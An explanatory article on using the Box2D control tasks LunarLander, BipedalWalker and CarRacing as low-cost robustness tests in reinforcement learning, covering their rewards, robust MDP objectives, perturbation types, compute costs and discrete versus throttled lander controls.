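# Box2D control tasks as low-cost tests of robustness in reinforcement learning

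## The three tasks and what a robustness test on them measures

LunarLander, BipedalWalker and CarRacing are three small simulated control tasks for reinforcement learning. In LunarLander, a computer program fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. In BipedalWalker, it controls the hips and knees of a two-legged robot, and in CarRacing it steers a car around a track. All three run on Box2D, a free physics engine for two-dimensional games. In a robustness test, researchers train a program on the standard version of a task, then weaken gravity, corrupt a sensor reading or repaint the road, and measure how much worse the program does.

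### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learning program, or agent, works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, which may be a list of numbers or an image, and chooses an action. The simulator then moves forward a fraction of a second and produces the next observation and a reward, a number that scores that step. An episode is one run of this loop from a start to an end point such as a crash, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the return.

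How an episode ends affects training. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) distinguish termination, where the state of the task ends the episode (the lander has crashed), from truncation, where a time limit ends it. The learning algorithm counts all future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of the reward the policy would still have received. In their example of a race, if crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a car about to crash just beyond the line loses no reward for the crash, so training doesn't discourage a reckless finish.

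Three training algorithms recur in the experiments on these tasks. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate the future reward from each available action, and its policy takes the action with the highest estimate. It needs a short list of actions to compare, so it suits engines that are either on or off, not a continuous throttle. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, and makes an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. The expectation comes from a learned estimate of the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from there. Soft actor-critic (SAC) estimates the value of actions, as DQN does, but trains a separate network to choose them, so it can handle continuous commands. It also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives during training.

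### What Box2D simulates

Erin Catto created Box2D and releases it under the MIT licence, so anyone can use it for free. It simulates rigid bodies, which move and turn in a plane but never bend. Each body has a position, a velocity, a mass and one or more shapes. The shapes' outlines determine what the body collides with, and their density normally determines its mass. In the Box2D manual's chapter *Simulation*, a static body, such as the ground, stays still whatever hits it, while forces and torques move a dynamic body, such as a lander or a robot's thigh.

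Joints connect bodies. A joint can have a limited range of motion, as a human elbow does, and a motor with a target speed and a maximum force or torque. Box2D applies whatever force or torque is needed to reach that speed, up to the maximum. When two shapes touch, contact forces keep them from overlapping and friction resists sliding between them. Towers and colleagues single out collisions and contact forces as the advance over simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, which neglect both.

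The engine computes all this in fixed time steps, 50 a second in *lunar lander*, the older source code of LunarLander. The result is an approximation. Catto describes the engine's constraints as "not fully satisfied", and notes that long chains of joints stretch and that very strong gravity can make a simulation less stable. (Catto's current manual covers version 3.2. EnvPool, a library with its own copies of the three tasks, builds them on version 2.4.2 and checks them against the standard ones, as EnvPool's *Box2D* records. The concepts carry over between versions, but the numerical details may not.)

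Such an engine is useful for robustness tests because gravity, density, friction and motor strength are numbers that a researcher can change in a line of code. Changing them on a real robot takes much longer.

### The three tasks in their default form

Oleg Klimov wrote all three tasks in the early days of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit that gave reinforcement learning tasks a common interface. Brockman and colleagues described the toolkit in *OpenAI Gym* (2016), and the Farama Foundation now maintains Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. Farama Foundation's *Box2D* describes the three tasks as "toy games" that have become popular benchmarks.

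| Task | Observation | Action | Step limit | Solved threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 numbers | one of 4 engine choices | 1,000 | 200 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 numbers | 4 motor commands, each from −1 to 1 | 1,600 | 300 |
| CarRacing | colour image, 96 by 96 pixels | steering, gas and brake | 1,000 | 900 |

The lander starts at the top of the screen with a random push. The policy receives 8 numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the velocity in each direction, the tilt, the rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires the main engine, the left or right side engine, or nothing (a continuous variant takes throttle commands instead). According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more upright. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points,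 while firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points a frame and firing a side engine subtracts 0.03. The last step brings +100 if the lander comes to rest and −100 if it crashes or leaves the screen. The Farama Foundation used to describe this final amount as an addition to the last step's reward but now describes it as a replacement, a difference that will seldom matter much.

EnvPool lists the reward for descending to the pad as about 100 to 140 points. Coming to rest adds 100 and leg contact adds 20, so a clean landing should earn about 220 to 260 points before fuel use, and every 100 frames of main engine use subtract 30 points. A return of 200 therefore indicates a tidy landing on the pad. A lander that comes to rest beside the pad still collects the final 100 points but may well end up below 200. Because a drop in return need not mean more crashes, a good robustness test reports both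 the return and how often the lander crashes.

BipedalWalker's observation is longer, at 24 numbers. Four describe the hull (angle, rate of rotation, horizontal and vertical speed), eight give the angle and speed of the two hips and two knees, two show whether each leg touches the ground, and ten are range-finder readings of the terrain. The observation does not include the robot's position along the course. Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* describes a reward of 300 points or a little more for walking to the far end, with a small penalty for motor torque and a 100-point penalty for a fall. The episode ends when the hull touches the ground or the robot passes the end of the course. A score of 300 therefore requires walking nearly the whole course without wasting much torque. The default ground is slightly uneven; a Hardcore version adds obstacles and allows 2,000 steps.

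Sources differ on what the four motor commands do. The Farama Foundation describes them as motor speeds, whereas *BipedalWalker v2*, an older table of the task's inputs and outputs, lists torque control as the default. A Box2D motor has both a target speed and a maximum torque, so the two descriptions may refer to two parts of the same command. Checking the code first would help anyone who wants to test a walker with weaker motors.

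In CarRacing, the policy sees the car and track from above, with a strip of indicators at the bottom for speed, wheel sensors, steering position and rotation. The simulator generates a new track for every episode. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* gives the reward as −0.1 for every frame and 1000/N for the first visit to each of the track's N tiles, so a car that covers every tile in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. Driving far off the track ends the episode with a reward of −100.

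To reach the threshold of 900 in a single episode, the car must visit every tile within the time limit. The episode ends early with a completed lap only once the car has visited them all. (A setting that should accept 95% does not currently work.) A car that misses one tile and never returns to it drives until frame 1,000, loses 100 points in frame penalties, and finishes with 900 − 1000/N. Clipping one corner can therefore lower a fast driver's score by nearly 30 points, mostly through the extra frame penalties. Since version 3 of the task, a finished lap also counts as a termination, so the reckless finish that Towers and colleagues describe carries no penalty here.

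By convention, Gymnasium raises a task's version number whenever the task's behaviour changes. Version 1 of BipedalWalker made the motors stronger and faster and increased ground friction, and version 3 changed the range-finder's readings. Robustness researchers make these kinds of changes on purpose, so returns from different versions of a task are not comparable.

### The worst case and the average

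The usual formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out, of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward $r$ for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a transition model $P$, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix those probabilities; nothing earlier matters. In the Box2D tasks the engine supplies $P$, and a change of gravity or friction is a change of $P$. The expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ is

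$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right]$$

where $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The solved thresholds above refer to the plain sum, without the discount.

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest $R$ under one transition model, that of the nominal task, meaning the task with its default settings. The robust problem replaces this one model with a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of models that might turn out to be true:

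$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P)$$

For each policy, find the physics in the set under which it does worst; then pick the policy whose worst result is best. Grand-Clément reads this as a game in which the designer first commits to a policy and an adversary then chooses $P$. In the basic version the adversary chooses once, before the episode starts. Gravity may be anything in the range, but it does not change halfway down. (The notes treat tasks with finitely many states and actions. The objective carries over to Box2D, with its continuous positions and speeds, but not every theorem does.)

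The worst-case return depends on the choice of $\mathcal{P}$. LunarLander accepts any gravity from 0 to −12, with −10 as the default. A worst case over that full range includes weightlessness, where the craft does not fall, so a low score may reflect failure at a task other than landing. Experimenters also cannot try every value in a continuous range. The lowest return among the few they try is an optimistic estimate of the worst case, because an untried value may give a lower return.

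Other researchers optimise the average instead. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tasks with built-in perturbations, defines the goal as the highest expected return under those perturbations. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) briefly argues that optimising for the worst case is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an enemy. A compromise is to optimise over a chosen quantile of the possible models. The average and the worst case can rank policies differently. In an invented example, two LunarLander policies are tested in ten equally likely gravity settings. The first scores 250 in nine settings and −100 in the tenth, while the second scores 200 in all ten. The first policy has the higher average, 215 to 200, but its worst score is −100, compared with 200 for the second. The right measure depends on how bad a crash would be, which can't be determined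 from the simulator.

One of Grand-Clément's examples applies to most policies in this literature. A policy repeatedly reaches a fork where one branch earns a point and the other earns nothing, and the adversary has fixed in advance which is which. Without memory, the policy can do no better than choose at random every time, for half of the possible reward. If it has memory, it can choose at random once, note the result, and take the good branch from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the guaranteed returns are about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it, out of a possible 4.7. In LunarLander, the 8 numbers in the observation include neither gravity nor wind, so a policy that reads only the current observation cannot work out which physics applies and adjust to it. It has to use one way of flying that is tolerable under all the conditions it might face.

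### Where a perturbation can enter

So far only the physics has varied, but a perturbation, meaning any deliberate change to the task, can also affect other parts of the loop between agent and environment. Gu and colleagues distinguish changes to the observation, the reward, the action and the environment. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust training methods, adds timing and appearance as separate categories.

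A perturbed observation gives the policy false information about the simulated world without changing the world itself. In LunarLander, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) makes small, deliberately misleading changes to the 8 numbers in the observation before a trained DQN, PPO or SAC policy receives them. With a perturbed action, the policy's information is correct but the engines receive the wrong command. Gymnasium includes a tool for this, StickyAction, which randomly repeats the previous action, so the lander's engine would sometimes keep firing after the policy had switched it off. A dynamics shift, such as changing gravity from −10 to −8, leaves the observation and command intact but changes the command's effect.

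Timing is easy to overlook because the simulator, unlike a real machine, waits for the policy to act. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list a tool called DelayObservation, which delays observations. LunarLander runs at 50 steps a second, so with a five-step delay the policy steers by information a tenth of a second old. RepeatAction, added in April 2026, makes control coarser by repeating each action for a fixed number of steps. CarRacing is the obvious task for testing changes in appearance, because it has an option that recolors the track and background at every reset without changing the driving problem.

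A researcher could also add random noise to the reward, such as the points CarRacing gives for each tile. This may make a policy learn less well during training. After training, the policy no longer uses the reward, so the noise changes the recorded score but not the driving.

These headings overlap a little (a late observation is also a wrong one), but they are worth keeping separate because protection against one kind of change does not guarantee protection against another. In tests on other simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues found that a version of SAC trained with varied physics performed best under changed dynamics and delays. A version of PPO trained against an attacker that altered its observations did best when observations or actions changed. Combined changes lowered scores more than any single change did, and the strongest methods fell below half of their nominal score under them.

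A description of a robustness test also needs more detail than "we changed gravity", because landing under gravity that stays 20% weaker for a whole episode is quite different from landing under gravity that jumps to a new value at every step. Chen and colleagues specify where each perturbation enters, which quantity it changes, how large the change is, and whether the value is preset, random or chosen by an adversary. They also record how often it changes within an episode and which random seed produced it.

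### Perturbing the training or testing a frozen policy

In many robustness experiments, the researcher trains a policy, fixes the network's weights, and only then changes the task. This corresponds to the inner half of the robust objective, the minimum over $P$ for a given $\pi$, which Grand-Clément calls policy evaluation. Chen and colleagues test all their methods this way, with five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition. They repeat the training because it is random, and two runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of quite different quality.

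Perturbing the environment during training changes the policy, so it tests whether the task can be learned under the perturbation. If a lander trained at a gravity of −8 lands well at −8, the task is learnable at that gravity. Measuring robustness requires testing the same frozen policy at a different gravity. The problem is less obvious when a policy is trained on a range of gravities and tested within that range. It may do very well, and it deserves credit for handling the whole range, but the test doesn't expose it to new conditions.

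Domain randomisation is the standard way of training on such a range. Before each episode, the program draws a new version of the task at random, for instance with a gravity between −12 and −8, so the policy cannot specialise in a single version. This trains the policy for a high average of $R(\pi,P)$ over the draws rather than a high minimum, so it can still fail on a rare, difficult version if it does well enough on the common ones. The researcher also has to choose the range beforehand, and good results inside it do not guarantee good results outside it. The term can mislead because it covers appearance as well as physics. CarRacing's built-in `domain_randomize` option varies only the colours of the track and background, so a policy trained with it gets no practice on a slippery road.

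## Why cheap tasks are used, and one test of whether they mislead

Comparing the robustness of two learning methods takes a lot of computation, because the researcher has to train each method several times and then test every trained policy under every changed condition. Small tasks make this practical, but their results could mislead if the method that does better on LunarLander does worse on larger tasks. Two researchers checked for this by repeating a computationally demanding study on small tasks, although the study was about learning algorithms in general, not robustness.

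### What a training run costs

Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *ARLBench*, a benchmark for methods that tune the settings of learning algorithms, timed single training runs on tasks of different sizes. The table gives their times in seconds. Pong is an Atari video game that the policy plays from screen images, and Ant is a four-legged robot in a 3D simulator. (The SAC run used the continuous variant of LunarLander.)

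| Algorithm | LunarLander | Pong | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 126 | 1,161 | 122 |
| DQN | 95 | 2,603 | – |
| SAC | 365 | – | 492 |

At these speeds, training a hundred DQN policies one after another takes under three hours for LunarLander and three days for Pong. Ant is a much more complicated machine than the lander, but with PPO it trains just as fast when its physics runs on a graphics processor (GPU). When the same group used a standard training library and ran Ant's physics on ordinary processors, PPO took 249 seconds for LunarLander and 1,049 for Ant. LunarLander therefore saves time over 3D robot simulations on an ordinary computer, but the saving may be very small in a laboratory with modern GPUs. The saving over games played from images is large in both settings.

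LunarLander also doesn't need a GPU. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) trained each policy for it on a CPU in under two hours. They put the price of a Tesla P100, a GPU that could train Atari policies, at about $6,000, or roughly 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America (excluding Venezuela). In their experience, the main machine learning conferences seldom accepted a new reinforcement learning method without experiments on one of the large benchmarks, so the price of hardware affected who could publish.

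### Seeds, sweeps and replays

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one training run, so "100 seeds" means 100 separately trained policies. More seeds make a comparison more precise. If returns vary between runs with standard deviation $s$, and each of two methods gets $n$ runs, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

Suppose that, under weakened gravity, method A averages 20 points more than method B on LunarLander, and that $s$ is 60 for both. With five seeds per method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −68 to 108, so B could easily be the better method. With ten seeds, the interval is −36 to 76. With 100 seeds, it is 3 to 37, and A is probably better. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many runs.

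Obando-Ceron and Castro ran into this problem. Their first ten runs per method gave intervals too wide to draw any conclusions from. Increasing to 100 runs made the intervals much tighter and took little extra compute. The 200 runs in the invented example would take about seven hours at the PPO speed in the table. At five days per run, which was typical for Atari on a P100, they would take 1,000 GPU days for a single game.

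Extra test episodes can't replace extra seeds. A thousand landings by one policy measure that policy precisely, but they don't show whether another training run would produce one as good. More seeds also make rare failures easier to find. If 3% of a method's policies crash whenever the wind blows, a study with five seeds has an 86% chance of including none of them.

Testing over a wide range of perturbations also takes little compute. A sweep of ten gravity values and ten wind values, with 20 episodes per combination, requires 2,000 episodes, or at most two million simulation steps, for each policy. For 100 policies, that is at most 200 million steps. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) timed a Box2D scene of three polygons and two joints, about the size of the lander with its two legs. On a server with 128 processor cores, the engine alone ran nearly two million steps a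 second, fast enough to simulate the physics of the whole sweep in under two minutes. When a neural network was also choosing actions and learning from them, the speed fell to 24,000 steps a second, at which the sweep would take 2.3 hours. A frozen policy chooses actions but doesn't learn, so the sweep should take somewhere between those two times on that machine.

Finally, a person can watch what went wrong. A LunarLander episode lasts at most 20 seconds at normal speed, so watching 100 failed landings takes at most about half an hour. Each of the 8 numbers in the observation has a plain physical meaning, so a plot of height against vertical speed may be enough to tell a lander that braked too late from one that tipped over on touchdown. CarRacing replays are just as easy to watch, but the policy's input is an image, and it is harder to work out which part of the image caused a failure.

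### The Rainbow study on small tasks

After DQN learned to play Atari games, researchers proposed many improvements to it. In 2018, Hessel and colleagues combined six of them in one algorithm, Rainbow. Double Q-learning corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate future reward. Prioritised replay trains more often on past steps that the network predicted badly. Dueling networks estimate separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds. Multi-step learning adds up several real rewards before using an estimate for the rest, and noisy networks add randomness so that the policy explores. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the probabilities of different returns from an action, while plain DQN estimates only their average.

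The evidence for Rainbow came from 57 Atari games. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimated five days of training per run and five runs per game, which makes 1,425 GPU days, or 34,200 GPU hours, for one agent before any tuning. To learn what each of Rainbow's six components contributes, a researcher can add each one to DQN and remove each one from Rainbow. With DQN and Rainbow themselves, that makes 14 agents, which would take about 480,000 GPU hours at the same rate.

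Obando-Ceron and Castro tested whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions on small tasks. They ran the additions and removals on LunarLander and three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. With 100 runs per agent and task, this comes to 5,600 runs. LunarLander was the slowest of the four, at just under two hours per run. *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2021) gives a lower figure of 10 to 20 minutes for these tasks. The experiment would take about 1,900 CPU hours at 20 minutes a run, or 11,200 at two hours. They also used MinAtar, five Atari games shrunk to a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Each of those runs took 12 to 14 hours on a P100, so this part of the study was impractical on a laptop.

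The main conclusion from Atari held on the small tasks. The value of each component again varied from task to task, but the agent with all six was the best overall choice. Distributional learning, which had looked like a reliable improvement on Atari, gave mixed results. Adding it alone to DQN sometimes lowered the score, for instance on the pendulum, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised the score, for instance on the car in the valley. On LunarLander, however, the agents without it did poorly. Testing only on the car task might well have led to the opposite advice from testing only on LunarLander, which is a good reason not to rest a general claim on one small task.

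Another result is better evidence that small tasks can lead to something new. A loss function determines how strongly a network's prediction errors count. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large errors, and adjusts the network's weights with an optimiser called RMSProp. Obando-Ceron and Castro tried the simpler mean-squared error with a newer optimiser, Adam. DQN improved greatly on every small task and sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. The new combination also clearly beat the standard one on 60 Atari games, with five runs each. With RMSProp, the Huber loss still tended to do better, which explains why DQN's inventors chose it.

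The researchers already knew the Atari results when they made the Rainbow comparison, and they admit that "it is much easier to revisit something than to discover it". The loss function result is the only one they found on the small tasks first and then confirmed on the large ones. The study also tested components of algorithms, not robustness, since the researchers did not change the gravity or corrupt observations after training. It therefore supports using LunarLander to compare learning methods, but supports using it to test robustness only by analogy.

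### Whether rankings carry over

Critics worry that researchers will tune their methods to small tasks and that the resulting rankings won't hold elsewhere. Obando-Ceron and Castro reply that they don't want to replace the large benchmarks. They ask researchers to treat small tasks as one more tool, and reviewers not to dismiss a paper merely because it uses them. The loss-function result fits this modest claim well, since the idea came from small tasks and was then checked on Atari.

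Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, accepts much of the worry that small tasks can mislead and extends it to large benchmarks. Even within Atari, the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games. Algorithm settings and the length of training can also change how methods rank. Castro recommends tuning a method on one set of tasks, comparing it with others on a different set, and reporting each task separately instead of relying on an average. He still holds that carefully designed small experiments can give results that transfer to Atari, but he supports this with his own study with Obando-Ceron, so it adds no independent evidence.

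The ranking of algorithms can reverse with training length. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared relatives of DQN on Atari after 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, and after 200 million frames, about 38 days. Distributional methods lead after the long training, but three of them had median scores between 0.05 and 0.09 after the short training, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. Dueling networks, a design from 2016, scored 0.23. Korkmaz attributes this to distributional methods learning a more detailed picture, which requires more data before the detail helps. Researchers had assumed that these methods would also be the ones to beat after short training, which made newer work look stronger than it was. One method with a published gain of 82% over its usual rival beat dueling networks by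 only 11%. The experiment varied the amount of training, not the size of the task, but small tasks usually come with short training (Becktepe and colleagues allow PPO one million steps on LunarLander and ten million on Atari), so the same reversal could occur between small and large tasks.

*ARLBench* gives more encouraging evidence. Becktepe and colleagues trained PPO with 256 combinations of settings on 21 tasks, ten times each, and looked for the five tasks that best predicted how the settings would rank on average across all 21. The chosen five included the discrete variant of LunarLander, and their prediction had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full result, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the five also included two Atari games and a simulated humanoid, and all five were among the 21 tasks whose average they predicted. For DQN, the best five tasks did not include LunarLander.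 The result supports using LunarLander as part of a mixed group but does not show how well it would predict anything alone. The rankings also compare settings of one algorithm under normal conditions, not different algorithms under perturbation.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found that small training runs accurately predicted the performance of runs with up to 100 times more computation. But they fitted a separate law within each of two game-like environments, so the finding applies to larger runs on the same task, not to different tasks. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of methods differs from task to task. None of these studies compares robustness rankings on Box2D tasks with rankings on larger ones. Until someone does, it seems sensible to treat a robustness ranking from LunarLander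 as applying only to LunarLander, and to repeat any surprising result on a larger task before relying on it.

### Two-dimensional physics on a GPU

In the usual arrangement, Box2D runs on the CPU and the neural network on a GPU, and the program spends time moving data between the two. Matthews and colleagues wrote a stripped-down version of Box2D, Jax2D, in JAX, a Python library for programs that run on GPUs. The whole training loop can then stay on the GPU. They measured these top speeds, in steps per second:

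| | Box2D | Jax2D |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | 1,982,000 | 9,049,000 |
| With training | 24,000 | 824,000 |

The gain depends on running thousands of copies of a task at once. When only the engines are compared, Box2D is faster below 1,024 copies. The training figures come from two different training libraries, so the more than thirtyfold gain cannot be credited to the engine alone. The Jax2D scene contained more objects, though, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to Jax2D.

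Kinetix, the set of tasks that Matthews and colleagues built on this engine, can generate tens of millions of physics puzzles. The policy controls motors and thrusters and must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. A billion training steps took 7 to 14 hours on one GPU, depending on puzzle size. Policies trained for five billion steps on random puzzles could solve some of 74 hand-made puzzles not used in training. For the largest puzzle size, however, the policy trained on random puzzles did worse than random actions, because many random puzzles are trivial or impossible. Training went better when it favoured puzzles that the policy solved some of the time. Domain randomisation over a very wide range of physics may run into the same difficulty.

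By late 2026, the training system in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* (2026) could compile Kinetix directly, along with other suites. In speed tests on several other suites, *Jaxnasium* (2026) found that tasks written in JAX were typically the fastest. Researchers who need the standard tasks can instead use EnvPool to run many copies in parallel on the CPU, as Becktepe and colleagues did for LunarLander. *EnvPool* (2022) reports three million steps a second on 3D robot tasks with 256 processor cores, about 19 times the speed of the usual Python version.

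One of the 74 hand-made Kinetix puzzles is a remake of LunarLander, but it can't replace the original in a robustness test. Its main reward is +1 for success and −1 for touching a red shape, so LunarLander's threshold of 200 doesn't apply. The standard observation also includes each object's mass, density and friction, so a Kinetix policy can observe a change in friction directly and adjust to it, which a LunarLander policy can't do. Jax2D simulates only two dimensions and does not aim for transfer to real robots.

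## LunarLander with on-off engines and with throttled engines

LunarLander has two variants with the same craft, terrain and physics but different engine controls. In the discrete variant, each engine is on or off, and in the continuous variant, the policy sets a throttle. The choice of variant limits which learning algorithms a researcher can use. It also changes how much a given amount of noise disturbs the flight, so a robustness result from one variant may not hold for the other.

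### The two sets of commands

In the discrete variant, the policy picks one of four actions each frame. Action 0 does nothing, 1 fires the left side engine, 2 fires the main engine and 3 fires the right side engine. The engines always fire at full power.

In the continuous variant, the policy outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. The first controls the main engine, which stays off below 0. From 0 to 1 its power rises evenly from 50% to 100%, so a command of 0.5 gives 75%. The second number controls the side engines, and neither fires between −0.5 and 0.5. Below −0.5 the left engine fires and above 0.5 the right one, at 50% power near the threshold and 100% at the end of the range. (The Farama Foundation's wording could suggest the reverse for the left engine, but *lunar_lander.py*, the version 2 source code, gives full power at −1.)

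| | Discrete variant | Continuous variant |
|---|---|---|
| Main engine power | 0 or 100% | 0, or 50% to 100% |
| Side engine power | 0 or 100% | 0, or 50% to 100% |
| Main and side engine together | no | yes |
| Main engine fuel cost per frame | 0.30 points | 0.15 to 0.30 points |
| Side engine fuel cost per frame | 0.03 points | 0.015 to 0.03 points |

A continuous policy can copy anything a discrete policy does, for instance by sending (1, 0) for the main engine and (−1, 1) for the right side engine. It can also steer while the main engine is firing, which a discrete policy can't do. The constants in the source code imply that, at the default gravity, the main engine's average thrust at full power is about 1.75 times the craft's weight. To descend upright at a steady speed, a discrete policy therefore has to fire it in about 57% of frames, which leaves 43% for steering. Close to the strongest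 gravity setting, −12, only 31% remain. A continuous policy can steer in every frame at any gravity, so stronger gravity reduces only the discrete policy's time for steering.

### Fuel cost and random thrust

In both variants, the code multiplies the fuel penalty by the engine's power. A main engine at half power incurs half the penalty and produces half the thrust, so throttling down doesn't reduce the penalty per unit of thrust. Hovering loses about 0.17 points per frame in both variants. Fuel never runs out, and burning it doesn't make the craft lighter.

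The engines' thrust is also random by design. In every frame, the code draws random numbers that scale the main engine's thrust to between 50% and 150% of its average, and a side engine's to between 75% and 125%. These numbers also add a small push at right angles to the thrust. Both variants draw the numbers in the same way and multiply the result by the engine's power. *gmgn 0.4.3*, a third-party Rust copy of version 3, uses the same fuel and thrust formulas.

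Every LunarLander policy trains with noisy engines, even on the nominal task. The standard deviation of the main engine's thrust is 29% of its average in a single frame, but only about 9% over ten frames of firing, because the errors partly cancel. A robustness test that adds a few per cent of fresh noise to each frame's thrust will therefore hardly be noticeable. Making the engine 10% weaker for the whole episode is a more serious test, because that error never cancels.

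### What Pontryagin's principle does and doesn't justify

The Farama Foundation explains the on-off engines by Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result in the mathematics of optimal control. According to its documentation, the best choice is always full throttle or none. The argument holds for many landing problems, and Leparoux, Hérissé and Jean (2022), in *Structure of optimal control for planetary landing with control and state constraints*, work it out for a rocket with position $r$, velocity $v$ and mass $m$:

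$$\dot r=v,\qquad \dot v=\frac{T}{m}u-g,\qquad \dot m=-q\lVert u\rVert$$

The dots stand for rates of change, $T$ is the maximum thrust, $g$ is gravity and $q$ is the rate at which the engine burns fuel at full power. The control $u$ has a direction $d$ and a size $\alpha$, which is the throttle. The principle attaches a kind of price to each quantity, meaning how much a little more of it would improve the final result. At each moment, the best control maximises the sum of the rates of change, each multiplied by its price. The part of this sum that depends on the throttle is

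$$\alpha\left(\frac{T}{m}\langle p_v,d\rangle-p_m q\right)$$

where $p_v$ and $p_m$ are the prices of velocity and mass. The first term in the brackets is the benefit of pushing in direction $d$, and the second is the cost of the fuel. If the benefit is larger, more throttle is always better, so the engine should run at its maximum. If the cost is larger, it should run at its minimum. An intermediate throttle can be optimal only if the two stay exactly equal for a while, and Leparoux and colleagues show that this doesn't happen in generic cases. The optimal landing has at most three phases, at maximum, minimum and then maximum thrust. In the simplest case, a vertical descent that uses as little fuel as possible, the engine stays off and then burns at full power until touchdown.

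The argument depends on both the motion and the cost being linear in the throttle. *Fuel-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Lunar Vertical Landing* (2024) extends it to a cost that also penalises the thrust angle but is still linear in the throttle. The same principle gives a different answer in *Optimal Powered Descent Guidance with Pyramid-Shaped Approach-Angle Constraints*, where Frenkel and Shaferman (2026) minimise the square of the thrust acceleration over the flight. Their optimal thrust varies continuously and is piecewise linear in time. They wanted continuous thrust partly because on-off thrust can be hard to implement in practice.

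LunarLander's own reward is closer to the fuel-saving problem. Its fuel cost is proportional to power, and its other terms depend on the craft's position, speed, tilt and leg contact, not directly on the throttle. But the principle assumes that the engine can switch at any instant and delivers the expected thrust. LunarLander's engine can switch only 50 times a second, and its thrust is random. One frame at full power changes the craft's speed by about 0.35 metres per second on average, and one at half power by about 0.17. A throttle therefore allows finer corrections just before touchdown.

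The principle also doesn't explain why the discrete variant has only four actions. If the main engine is either on or off, and the side engines push left, right or not at all, there are six combinations. The discrete variant leaves out the two that fire the main engine and a side engine together.

Most importantly for robustness, a fuel-optimal landing may leave no margin for error. Suppose a policy lets the craft fall, then fires the engine at full power at the last moment when it could still stop at ground level. If the engine is 10% weaker than expected, the craft hits the ground at nearly half the speed it had when braking began. The policy can't correct the error because the engine is already at full power. A policy that brakes earlier uses more fuel and scores slightly lower on the nominal task, but it has thrust in reserve.

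### Which algorithms can run

DQN runs only on the discrete variant and SAC, in its usual form, only on the continuous one, while PPO can use either. *Continuous versus discrete action spaces for deep reinforcement learning* (Stopforth and Moodley, 2019) compared DQN on the discrete variant with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) on the continuous one. DDPG trains one network to output a command and another to estimate how good that command is. This comparison changes both the algorithm and the engine controls, so it can't separate their effects. Training PPO on both variants comes closer to isolating the effect of the controls.

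Another option is to give DQN a list of throttle settings. In September 2025 the Farama Foundation added a tool for this, DiscretizeAction, to Gymnasium. The choice of settings matters because of the thresholds. For example, allowing the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for each command makes 25 combinations. Three of the five values leave the main engine off, and three of the five leave the side engines off, so the 25 actions have only nine different effects. DQN has to learn separately that the other 16 are duplicates.

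### The same noise can be a different disturbance

In the continuous variant, a researcher can perturb an action by adding a random number to each command. Take Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a policy that keeps the main engine off with a command of −0.05. The engine fires whenever the noise exceeds 0.05, which is half a standard deviation:

$$P(-0.05+\varepsilon>0)=P(Z>0.5)\approx 0.31$$

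Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The engine fires in 31% of frames, always at half power or more. Averaged over all frames, the unwanted thrust is about 16% of full power, enough to support 29% of the craft's weight at the default gravity. The policy will observe the craft falling much more slowly than its actions would produce without the noise.

A side command of 0, by contrast, rarely fires a side engine under the same noise. The noise must exceed 0.5 in either direction, which is five standard deviations. This happens about once in 1.7 million frames, or nearly ten hours of flight.

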